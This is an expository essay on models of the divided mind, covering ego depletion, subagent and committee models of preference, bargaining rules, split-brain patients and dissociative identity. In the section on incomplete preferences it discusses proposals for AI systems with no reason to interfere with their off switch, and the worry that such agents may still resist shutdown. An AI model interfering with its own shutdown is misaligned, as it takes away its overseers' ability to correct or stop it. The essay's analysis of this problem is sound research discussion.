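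Large replications found little or no sign that exerting self-control drains a limited store. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same computer-based experiment with more than 2,100 participants and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister on the theory, led another attempt with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, which reported an effect of 0.06 in 2021. A project with 12 laboratories did find an effect, of about 0.1. Earlier evidence had also cast doubt on the theory. Ainslie cites a 2006 experiment in which people who merely expected a demanding task lost as much self-control as those who had done one. He thinks people become less willing to make an effort because they feel they have been good enough, or soon will be.

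These results weaken one of the later dual-self models. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) revised their theory because the original gave different predictions depending on whether two decisions were made together or an instant apart. The new version includes a mental resource that recent self-control runs down, making further restraint harder. If depletion is close to zero, that part of the model has little to explain. The 2006 model doesn't depend on depletion, because remembering a long number makes cake harder to resist at the moment of choice, regardless of what the person did earlier.

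## The mind as a committee of subagents: when does it act like one agent?

In the planner-doer models, one part of the person has authority over the other. In another family of models, every part has the same power to block changes it dislikes. The AI researcher John Wentworth set out this idea in 2019 in *Why Subagents?*, which gives the example of a person who will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth treats that person as a committee of subagents, parts of a mind modeled as having their own goals. Whether such a committee can remain a committee, or must end up behaving like one agent with one utility function, is still in dispute.

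### A committee with vetoes

Suppose a mind has two subagents, one that gives a pizza 1 point for having pepperoni and one that gives it 1 point for having mushrooms. The mind accepts a change only if at least one subagent gains and neither loses, so it will add either topping to its pizza but won't trade one for the other.

The stamp collector's money pump doesn't work on this mind, because its preferences, though incomplete, are not circular. Every swap it accepts raises the total of the two scores, so no chain of swaps can lead back to the pizza it started with.

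The reverse is also true. If a mind's preferences over a finite set of options contain no circles, some committee with vetoes has exactly those preferences. The committee has two members for each pair of options, x and y, between which the mind has no preference. Both members rank all the options in a way that keeps the mind's existing preferences, but one puts x above y and the other puts y above x. The first ranking exists because adding "x above y" to the mind's preferences can't create a circle. A circle would need a chain of existing preferences that puts y above x, and there isn't one. The enlarged list therefore fits into a complete ranking, and the second ranking exists for the same reason. Together, the members agree on each preference the mind has and disagree on each pair it can't rank.

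The size of the smallest committee that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is two for pizzas with two possible toppings. It is three for the eight pizzas one can make from three toppings, if one pizza ranks above another only when it has all the other's toppings and at least one more. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

This construction derives committee members from gaps in a person's choices, whatever caused the gaps. Someone who can't say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the panda gets at least two members, even if they have never thought about the question. Order dimension therefore doesn't measure how many parts a person's brain has.

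Another reason Wentworth applied the model to people is that their preferences depend on their history. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" count as different outcomes. Nobody can swap one past for another, so the person never chooses between those two, and a committee can represent the resulting preferences. Similarly, past trades determine each trader's wealth in a financial market, so the market as a whole may have no utility function even if nobody can exploit it. Wentworth hypothesises that people behave roughly like such a committee. But adding history to the description of an option has the same drawback as adding hunger, because with enough additions the model fits any behaviour.

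### What the members gain from a contract

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell imagine choosing one pizza together when their tastes differ.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

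A simpler set of offers shows how much utility they lose this way. Suppose on 20% of nights they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80% they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The table shows what they eat and their average utilities under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
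| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David won't sign a contract in which both simply give up their vetoes, because he would lose too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the two draw lots when they sign. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one quarter, they eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom. Both gain as long as they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, whatever their exact utilities.

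The same method works whenever a committee prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. Without it, being unable to rank two options works just like being indifferent between them. The options then fall into groups of ties, and the groups have a complete order, so a utility function exists. A committee that keeps signing contracts until it has nothing left to gain will therefore become a single utility maximiser.

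The argument assumes that David and John expect the same offers. If David thought chances to swap to pepperoni were much more common than John did, there might be no odds that suited both, although they could then bet on who was right. The argument also assumes that the contract is binding. On a night when John has a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, he would rather veto the swap, and the plan fails if he can. Another problem is that the members consider only the next swap when trading but think far ahead when signing the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, and suggest that evolution or a designer might do the thinking ahead for them. Finally, many contracts would improve on the vetoes, and the members have to agree on one.

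### Can an agent keep its gaps?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed building AI systems with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they would have no reason to interfere with an off switch. The proposal may not work if incomplete preferences always become complete.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the theorems cited for the view that an agent must maximise expected utility or else make choices it could have improved on by its own standards. He found that none of them proves this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they meet four conditions, one of which is completeness. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will make choices it could have improved on.

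Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the loss in their example comes from the veto rule, which judges each swap alone. He proposed a rule that compares whole sequences of swaps. The agent rejects any sequence if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for one, and picks freely among the rest. An agent that has mushroom, and knows that it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni, will not end up with mushroom. If it can choose only between mushroom and anchovy, it may still take either. An agent that can't foresee the later offer may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it has lost anything, so it has no motive to change its preferences. This fits Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defines the victim of a money pump as an agent that pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions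 it would face.

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers will come. Thornley thought this makes little difference, since an agent with a rough forecast can compare the chances each plan gives it. In the pizza example, vetoing everything gives David 2.6 and John 1.2, while another plan gives them 2.8 and 1.4. An agent that chose its plan before the evening began would therefore reject vetoing everything, without needing a contract.

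In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Bradley argued that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposed a rule for choosing without them. Sami Petersen developed a version of this rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, then picks any of the rest that is not worse than a plan available earlier. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds both for agents that reconsider at every step and for those that predict their own later choices, and it extends to decisions under uncertainty.

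A remaining worry is that each free choice rules out some later ones, until the agent has no freedom left and acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay. Unforeseen options can remove some of an agent's freedom. But Petersen proved that if the options fall into several groups that the agent can't compare with one another, it can always choose freely among a set that includes at least one option from each group.

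Wentworth objected that this moves the problem to the start. The agent picks a plan, perhaps at random, and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences, which doesn't help someone who wants an AI system not to interfere with its off switch. Petersen replied that the same agent, facing the same choice again, might pick differently, unlike an agent with a fixed strict preference.

Wentworth and Lorell show that subagents who judge one offer at a time can do better by binding themselves to a contract. Thornley and Petersen show that incomplete preferences alone don't make an agent do worse than it could have, since a planner with the right rule avoids this. Both remedies limit the agent's freedom to decide each case as it comes, because it must either keep the contract or remember which options it has turned down.

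It is also unclear which rule an agent should follow under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds a pepperoni pizza and which a mushroom one, and the left box also contains olives. Someone who likes olives, but not enough to swap either pizza for the other, has no preference between the boxes' contents however the coin lands. That suggests they may take either box. But both boxes offer the same even chance of pepperoni or mushroom, and only the left one adds olives. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that they must take the left box. The opposite view rests on the principle that one should never count an option as worse if it never turns out worse. According to *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, any plausible theory that includes this principle breaks transitivity, and so exposes the agent to the money pump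 it was trying to avoid.

### Adding up or splitting the difference

If the members do agree to act together, they need a rule for combining their interests. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that only one kind of rule is possible if the group as well as each member maximises expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant:

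U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining doesn't need weights. It starts from what each member would get if they failed to agree, d, and picks the option that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Suppose a person has four free hours. One subagent gets 3 units of utility from each hour of work, and the other gets 2 from each hour of rest. If they can't agree, the person dithers all evening and both get nothing. With equal weights, the sum of their utilities for h hours of work is 3h + 2(4 − h) = 8 + h, which is highest when the person works all four hours and the subagents get 12 and 0. The Nash product, 3h × 2(4 − h), is highest when h is 2 and they get 6 and 4.

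The choice that maximizes the weighted sum depends on the units. If we had written the value of rest as 4 per hour instead of 2, which only changes the scale, the equally weighted sum would have the person rest all evening. Nash's solution would still be two hours of each, but it depends on what happens if the subagents don't reach a deal. If a person who can't decide falls asleep on the sofa for two hours, the subagent for rest gets 4 (at the original 2 per hour) without agreeing to anything, and Nash's solution gives it three of the four hours.

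The two rules also differ on whether the group acts like one agent. Suppose the whole evening must go to work or to rest. Each option gives one subagent nothing, so Nash's product is zero for both. Tossing a coin gives the subagents 6 and 4 on average, with a product of 24, so a group following Nash's rule prefers the toss to either result. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do this, because a toss is worth no more to it than the better result. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), any bargaining rule that requires treating the parties symmetrically before chance decides conflicts with expected utility in the same way. After the toss, the losing subagent would want to toss again.

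Self-interested parties may not reach the agreed solution. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) examines a solution that, like an equally weighted sum, counts every way of dividing a dollar between two risk-neutral people as equally good, provided that nothing is wasted. No game has exactly those divisions as its stable outcomes. If one stable outcome gave the whole dollar to the first person and another gave it to the second, each person could play their strategy from the outcome that favors them. Both would then get nothing, and this outcome would also be stable because neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

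### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that minds normally bargain internally and that a single utility maximiser is a special case. In *Coalitional agency*, he treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. One of these goals is to make the agent's goals more systematic, and it has to bargain with the others. A goal that gained influence early can keep it after other goals become more sophisticated, as childhood ambitions still influence adults.

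In 2025 Ngo argued against combining the subagents' utilities in a weighted sum. Under such a sum, each subagent gains by exaggerating what it wants, and one that gets nothing has a reason to break the deal. Ngo therefore expects subagents to agree on procedures that work even if everyone is selfish, such as "I cut, you choose" for dividing a cake. For a whole mind, he suggested combining beliefs through something like a betting market, plans through auctions and values through votes.

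Critics replied that an arrangement that wastes nothing already amounts to maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, perhaps with a coin toss to pick the weights. They also noted that chess programs plan well without any subagents. They argued that a coalition that works well enough looks like a single agent, just as the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small, closely cooperating organisms, looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. Ngo accepts that the coalition and single-agent models converge for an agent that plans almost perfectly, but thinks that any less capable planner, including a person, needs members who can object to a plan even when they can't say what is wrong with it. Ngo describes the theory as speculative, and so far it makes few testable predictions.

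*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats part of this question mathematically. The paper represents each subagent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. A subagent's welfare is the average logarithm of those probabilities. Subagents are combined by multiplying their probabilities, with a weight for each subagent, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

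Suppose one subagent assigns probability 0.6 to a walk, 0.3999 to reading and 0.0001 to television, and the other swaps the values for reading and television. With equal weights, the combination assigns the walk about 0.98, and the welfare of each subagent rises from −0.67 to −0.60. Both gain because each nearly rules out the other's second choice, leaving the walk, which both like best. The gain is fragile, since both lose if the smallest probability is 0.001 and the middle one is 0.399.

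Lee and colleagues prove that members cannot all gain in this way when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability always lies between the two members' own, so if both lean towards the walk, the one that leans further loses. The members also cannot all gain if the group averages their probabilities, which is like choosing a dictator at random. The logarithm suits language models because developers train them to give high probability to real text, but nobody has shown that it measures what a human motive gains or loses.

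### Parts that cannot sign contracts

Enforcement is the assumption that fits people worst among those that turn a committee into one agent. Nothing inside a person can force a motive to keep an earlier agreement. If people's parts could bind one another, nobody would need to lock up their savings or hand a friend £50 to stop themselves smoking. Ainslie's personal rules are imperfect contracts between these parts, enforced only by the person's expectation of keeping them. Ngo hopes that self-trust can make up for the missing enforcement, since someone who breaks their past self's commitments has little reason to expect their future self to keep theirs. But Ngo notes that earlier selves often know too little to tell which commitments will hold, and a promise can look foolish later to someone who knows more.

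The other assumptions hold only in part. Two motives active at the same moment draw on the same memories, so they may well share beliefs. A naive person's present and later selves don't, because today's self wrongly expects next Saturday's self to write the report. Committee members also need stable rankings, but hunger changes how much people care about taste, and the prices people put on bets don't match their choices between them. A person whose preferences are truly circular can't be a committee with vetoes.

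Tversky and Shafir's experiment gives some evidence about what kind of committee a person might resemble. More students kept their money when the offer included plastic pens as well as a metal one. Wentworth's committee wouldn't do this, because if no member objects to swapping the money for a metal pen, the plastic pens give none of them a reason to object. A committee whose members each held out for their favourite would do it, like the two people who both demand the whole dollar. But so would a single person who wants a clear reason to choose, which is the explanation Tversky and Shafir suggested.

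A brain might still contain something like the members of a committee. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on how evolution or training could produce subagents, gives the example of an animal that will have to fight or flee depending on how strong a predator turns out to be. If it must act fast, it may do better to work out both plans at once and pick one when it sees the predator. The essay leaves open whether the human brain has subagents, and one reader suggested a simpler explanation of inner conflict, that people can't hold a whole future in mind and so attend to one aspect at a time. A future that is attractive in one respect may be unpleasant in another, so a single evaluator whose attention shifts would seem to have conflicting subagents.

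An experimenter could try to tell these explanations apart by directing people's attention. If attention is responsible, someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one should become more willing after being asked to think about mushrooms. If a subagent that cares about pepperoni has a veto, it should block the swap whatever the person is thinking about.

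## Split-brain patients: are there two agents in one head?

Describing a person's choices as those of a committee of subagents leaves open whether the brain contains anything like subagents. One operation, callosotomy, seems to produce two candidates for such subagents. Surgeons sometimes perform it when drugs fail to control severe epilepsy. They cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres, to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. The deeper parts of the brain stay connected. Researchers call people who have had the operation split-brain patients.

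The psychologist William McDougall believed his mind did not depend on his brain being in one piece. According to Corballis (2010), McDougall asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill, but the operation was never done. The first patients to have the operation seemed to support McDougall, since they behaved normally and reported feeling unchanged. Then in the 1960s Roger Sperry, who had studied the operation in cats and monkeys, and his student Michael Gazzaniga found ways to test one hemisphere at a time.

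### How to reach one hemisphere at a time

The right hemisphere first receives whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at, and the left hemisphere receives whatever lies to the right. Touch also crosses over, so the right hemisphere receives what the left hand feels, and it controls that hand's fine movements. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum quickly passes information between the hemispheres, but in split-brain patients it has been cut. To show a picture to only one hemisphere, experimenters ask the patient to look at a dot and flash the picture to one side of it for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for the eyes to move to the picture.

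The best-known trial involved a boy known as P.S., whom Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested in the 1970s. They flashed a chicken's claw to the right of the dot and a snowy scene to the left, so his left hemisphere received the claw and his right hemisphere the snow. P.S. then pointed to the cards that went with what he had seen, from a set in full view. He chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Each choice suited the picture that the hemisphere controlling that hand had received.

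The experimenters then asked P.S. why he had chosen those cards. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow scene, but he could see that he was pointing to a shovel. He replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In Gazzaniga's view, the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly produces explanations for what the person does, including actions the left hemisphere did not start.

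Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, report that a woman known as TJ gave a similar explanation. She was trying to copy patterns with coloured blocks, a task the right hemisphere usually does better. Using her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said something was wrong with her eyesight. She quickly completed five of the six patterns with her left hand.

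Researchers often write that a patient's left hemisphere "says" one thing while the right "knows" another. This wording treats the hemispheres as two agents, which is the point in dispute. The claim that split-brain patients have two minds could mean that they have two streams of perception, two streams of consciousness or two sets of goals. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and only separate goals would make the hemispheres subagents.

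### Two streams of perception

The evidence for divided perception is strong. Most patients can't tell whether two pictures on opposite sides of the dot they are looking at are the same, although they can if both appear on one side. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, J.W., who saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

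J.W. did sometimes seem to combine the words. Given "bow" and "arrow", he drew a bow and arrow. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga report in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* that one patient with a complete callosotomy drew many more such combinations when he could see the paper than when he couldn't. He never combined pairs such as "break" and "fast", where neither word suggests the combined meaning. The two hemispheres probably took turns controlling one hand, so the words were combined on the paper rather than in the brain.

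Divided perception can be an advantage. In a 1994 experiment, split-brain patients searched for a target among other shapes about twice as fast when half the shapes were on each side as when all were on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the shapes were divided between the two sides.

But the separation is incomplete. In the review *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who come from both sides of the dispute, agree that patients can report whether and where a light flashed anywhere in view, either by speaking or by pointing with either hand. Patients can also judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. So a patient who reports seeing "nothing" on the left may mean that they saw something but couldn't identify or name it.

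### Two streams of consciousness

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, argued that split-brain surgery divides what patients perceive but leaves one perceiver. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the whole corpus callosum had been cut. The patients could locate and recognise things on both sides well above chance, whichever way they responded. According to the textbooks, such patients can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in words. How well the two patients did depended on which side a picture appeared on, but not on which hand they used. The same was true when they felt confident in their answers, and Pinto and colleagues took this confidence as a sign that the patients had consciously seen the picture.

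Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that two separate streams of consciousness could produce these results. Either hemisphere can direct either arm in simple pointing, so a correct answer from either hand may not require any transfer of information between hemispheres. Deeper connections may carry rough information about where something is. The hemispheres may also cue each other through behaviour. If a tiny movement of the eyes or face follows a flash on the left, the left hemisphere can detect that movement and work out where the flash was. The patients had years after surgery to learn to use such cues.

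A patient known as L.B. showed how cueing can work. When experimenters flashed numbers from 2 to 9 to his right hemisphere, he named them correctly but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Reaction times matter in this dispute because delays like his can reveal cueing. Pinto and colleagues pointed out that their patients located pictures about equally fast with either hand, but they did not report reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, where cueing is the most likely alternative explanation.

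Confidence may also be a poor guide to what a patient consciously perceives. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient called DDC was very bad at matching two items on opposite sides of the fixation dot, yet felt very confident about his answers, so his confidence didn't show that he had compared the items. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly and in steps.

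At a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported that some German patients showed no sign of unified control on a computerised version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, defended the earlier findings, but in his summary he concluded only that the operation does not "necessarily" create two conscious agents.

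These experiments measure how information moves between the hemispheres, and conclusions about consciousness don't follow directly from that. As de Haan and colleagues explain, there could be two agents who coordinate their actions, or one agent whose stream of experience doesn't fit together, like a film whose sound is out of sync.

### What one centimetre of fibres can do

Bekir and colleagues tested four of the German patients. In three of them, NR, TJ and LJ, surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. The fourth, BT, kept about a centimetre at the back, called the splenium. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that the surgeon stopped early because a nearby artery had become congested. The splenium mainly connects visual areas, so the researchers expected BT to transfer visual information between the hemispheres but nothing else.

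The researchers used five bedside tests: counting fingers held up to one side, locating a touch, naming an object by feel, copying block patterns and making gestures on spoken instructions. The table gives the number of correct answers on the parts of three tests that need information to cross between the hemispheres. The last row is a check that patients could do the touch test when nothing had to cross.

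| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Show on the same hand where it was touched | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |

BT also had no trouble with the block patterns or the gestures. The numbers are small, and he named only one more object correctly than NR did. The touch test separates the patients much more clearly. Together, the three patients with complete sections matched 7 of 41 touches across hands, no better than guessing, while BT matched all of his.

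Brain scans support the same conclusion. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. The usual links between the hemispheres remained in patients with partial sections, including one with only a centimetre left, but complete sections disrupted them widely. All four patients in Bekir's study still had their deeper connections, so those connections alone can't explain why BT did so well.

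BT had his first tests nearly six years after surgery. Earlier patients with a similar remnant, tested within six months, had failed some of the tests, so his brain may have gradually rerouted information through the surviving fibres. But nobody tested him soon after the operation, so he may never have had the problem.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch argues that BT has one mind, and that during a complete section there must be a moment when cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. This follows from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness belongs to whichever system is most strongly bound together by cause and effect. The German results fit the theory but don't test its claim about consciousness, because one mind with better or worse access to its own information would produce the same pattern of answers.

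### Two sets of goals

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain is a split mind only if each half has its own way of assigning values and setting goals. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, thought that the patient P.S. met this condition. His right hemisphere could not speak, but it handled language far better than that of any earlier patient, and he could spell out answers with Scrabble letters. The experimenters asked questions aloud with one word left out, such as "If you had your choice, what *blank* would you pick?", and flashed the missing word to his right hemisphere. P.S. could not say the word. When it was "job", he spelled "automobile race", mostly with his left hand. When they asked him aloud what he wanted to do for a living, he said he would be a draftsman.

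P.S. also rated words from good to bad, with each word shown to one hemisphere at a time. In the first session, his ratings were consistently more negative when the word went to the right hemisphere. About a month later, with a five-point scale and words chosen for their personal meaning, the ratings for the two hemispheres matched on 12 of 16 words, and only "dope" produced a gap of more than one point. He was hard to manage on the day of the first session but calm on the day of the second. LeDoux and colleagues suggest that the disagreement made him anxious, but with only two days to compare, a bad mood could equally have caused both the behaviour and the ratings.

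The difference over jobs is weak evidence of separate goals. It rests on a single answer from the right hemisphere, and the two ratings of "drafting" were within a point of each other. A boy with an intact brain might also name racing in one conversation and drafting in the next. When the questions went to the right hemisphere, P.S. spelled out his own name, his girlfriend's and a favourite actor's, so the two hemispheres shared most of their attachments. LeDoux and colleagues also warned that his unusual language abilities showed what is possible after the operation, not what is typical.

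Reports of patients' hands working against each other look more like a conflict of goals. *Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025), a review of cases in which a hand seems to act with its own purpose, describes patients who dressed themselves with one hand while the other undressed them, and a hand that closed a book as the other turned the page. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis described such conflicts in callosotomy patients in the 1940s. One of his patients, trying to buy bread, kept picking it up and putting it down.

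Such conflicts usually fade. Funnell and colleagues place them in the early stages of recovery from surgery. Mark reports that after sudden brain damage of any kind they generally end within a year, though they sometimes last for several. A woman described in *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* had damage to the corpus callosum from a burst blood vessel. For months, one hand would shut the wardrobe that the other was trying to open. Two and a half years later the conflicts had mostly stopped but occasionally returned when she was under stress.

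One hand can oppose the other without having a goal. Wafa (2026), in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, suggests that the operation frees the right hemisphere from the left's control over fine movements, so the left hand may handle whatever is within reach or interfere with what the right hand is doing. An agent that wanted a book kept shut should also do things like hide it before the other hand could open it. The reported acts respond only to what is happening at that moment, so they are evidence of conflicting actions but not of strategic conflict, as when people lock up their own savings to avoid spending them.

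De Haan and colleagues propose a better test. A patient would repeatedly pick one of four options by imagining a particular activity, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree on about 10 of 40 trials. If there is one chooser, they should agree on nearly all of them. The patient would have to be indifferent to the options, because two hemispheres with the same history would often agree on a favourite. Even independent choices would show only that there are two choosers, not that they want different things.

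### One mind, two minds or no whole number

Sperry concluded that each hemisphere has a conscious mind of its own. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter agrees that a split-brain patient has two minds, but thinks the patient is still one person. In her 2017 article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she writes that most philosophers have resisted the idea of two minds, largely because the patients so plainly seem to be one person. Some also worry about the moral and legal consequences of counting two psychological beings in one body.

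Tim Bayne has proposed that split-brain patients have a single stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres as attention moves. This fits an older experiment in which Sperry and colleagues showed patients faces made by joining the left half of one face to the right half of another. Patients mostly went by the right half when naming the face and by the left half when picking a matching picture, whichever hand they used. Bayne's proposal is harder to reconcile with a 1985 finding that split-brain patients could remember two separate sequences of patterns, one shown on each side, that people with intact brains could not hold in mind together. Bayne could reply that one of the two sequences was stored unconsciously, which is hard to rule out.

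Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the facts. The patients are too unified for two and too divided for one, and he thought this showed a fault in the ordinary idea of minds as things that can be counted. A related suggestion is that the hemispheres share some experiences and not others. Nagel's view fits the evidence best, because the number of minds a patient seems to have depends on the task. Patients can tell whether two lines on opposite sides of their visual field are aligned, but they can't compare two pictures shown the same way. The view makes few predictions, however, and evidence from BT, who differs from the other patients by a centimetre of fibres, may yet show that the change from one mind to two is abrupt.

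### What a severed brain shows about an intact one

Some people have taken split-brain patients as proof that everyone has a second, silent self in the right hemisphere. If the operation reveals two minds rather than creating them, both must have been there before, but an intact corpus callosum would have given each of them nearly everything the other had. The case of BT shows that very little of the callosum may be needed for this. *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a shared environment can also help align the hemispheres. In its eight patients, six of them with complete sections, watching a film made activity in the two hemispheres more synchronised, despite the loss of fibres that normally join them.

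The division in split-brain patients is also the wrong kind to explain most inner conflict. The hemispheres of P.S. received different information but mostly valued the same things. A smoker who wants to quit has the opposite problem of conflicting desires based on the same knowledge. Nothing in the split-brain evidence suggests that these desires sit in different hemispheres, and a division into two halves could not explain why some people with a dissociative disorder report many identities.

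The interpreter is the split-brain finding most likely to apply to everyone. P.S. gave a fluent, sensible and false reason for choosing the shovel, and a listener who didn't know about the snow could not have told from his answer that it was wrong. People with intact brains have much better access to the causes of their actions than he had on that trial, so they may invent reasons less often. But if the brain can produce a convincing reason without access to the cause, a sincere explanation is weak evidence of why someone acted, and a smoker's account of why they bought another packet should be checked against what they do.

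## Dissociative identity disorder, parts therapy and theories of inner parts

Split-brain surgery leaves at most two candidates for separate minds, but some people with intact brains report many more. Patients studied in the Netherlands and Belgium reported 13 identities on average, and one reported 39. They had dissociative identity disorder, which psychiatrists called multiple personality disorder until 1994.

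DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines dissociative identity disorder (DID) as having two or more distinct identity states, along with disruptions to the sense of self, memory and behaviour. People with the disorder also have repeated memory gaps, too large to be ordinary forgetting, for everyday events, personal information or traumatic experiences. The symptoms must cause distress or impair daily life, and must not come from a drug, another illness or an accepted cultural or religious practice. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) gives the prevalence as about 1.5% of American adults in a given year and about 5% of people in psychiatric care.

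The memory gaps are the strongest reason to think that the identities are separate agents. Someone without the disorder may be timid at work and loud at football, but they remember both. If a woman in one identity could not recall what she had learned in another, each identity would have to act on its own knowledge, much as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient do.

### Do the identities share a memory?

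Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested this with a method for detecting concealed knowledge. Eleven women with the diagnosis each chose two identities, one aware of a traumatic past and one with no memory of it. They answered 20 questions about themselves, such as their favourite food and the name of their primary school, once in each identity. Then, in the amnesic identity, they tried to give the other identity's answers. The researchers excluded one woman who did not report amnesia for those answers and another who found switching on request too strenuous.

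Two weeks later, the other nine women memorised three words in the amnesic identity, then watched a stream of words on a screen. They had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for a memorised word and "no" for any other. Some of the words they had to reject were details from their own questionnaires. People are slower to reject a word that matters to them. If the women had no access to the other identity's details, they should have rejected those details as quickly as irrelevant words.

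On average, the patients took 462 milliseconds to reject an irrelevant word, 487 for a detail from the other identity and 491 for a detail from the identity they were in. Yet a week earlier they had rated the other identity's details as hardly more relevant to them than the irrelevant words. A control group of 27 women had no second identity, so the researchers gave them extra irrelevant words instead. The women took 449 milliseconds for the ordinary irrelevant words, 452 for the extra ones and 480 for details about themselves. The researchers also tested 23 amateur actors who had invented two identities and were trying to hide what one of those identities knew. The actors were 26 milliseconds slower on the details they were supposed not to know, much as the patients were.

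The result is suggestive, but the study had only nine patients. Their slowing on details from the identity they were in should have been the clearest effect, but it was not statistically significant. A slow response could also reflect recognition without awareness. Huntjens and colleagues reply that the patients would then have rated the other identity's details as somewhat familiar. The ratings did lean slightly that way, so recognition without awareness remains possible.

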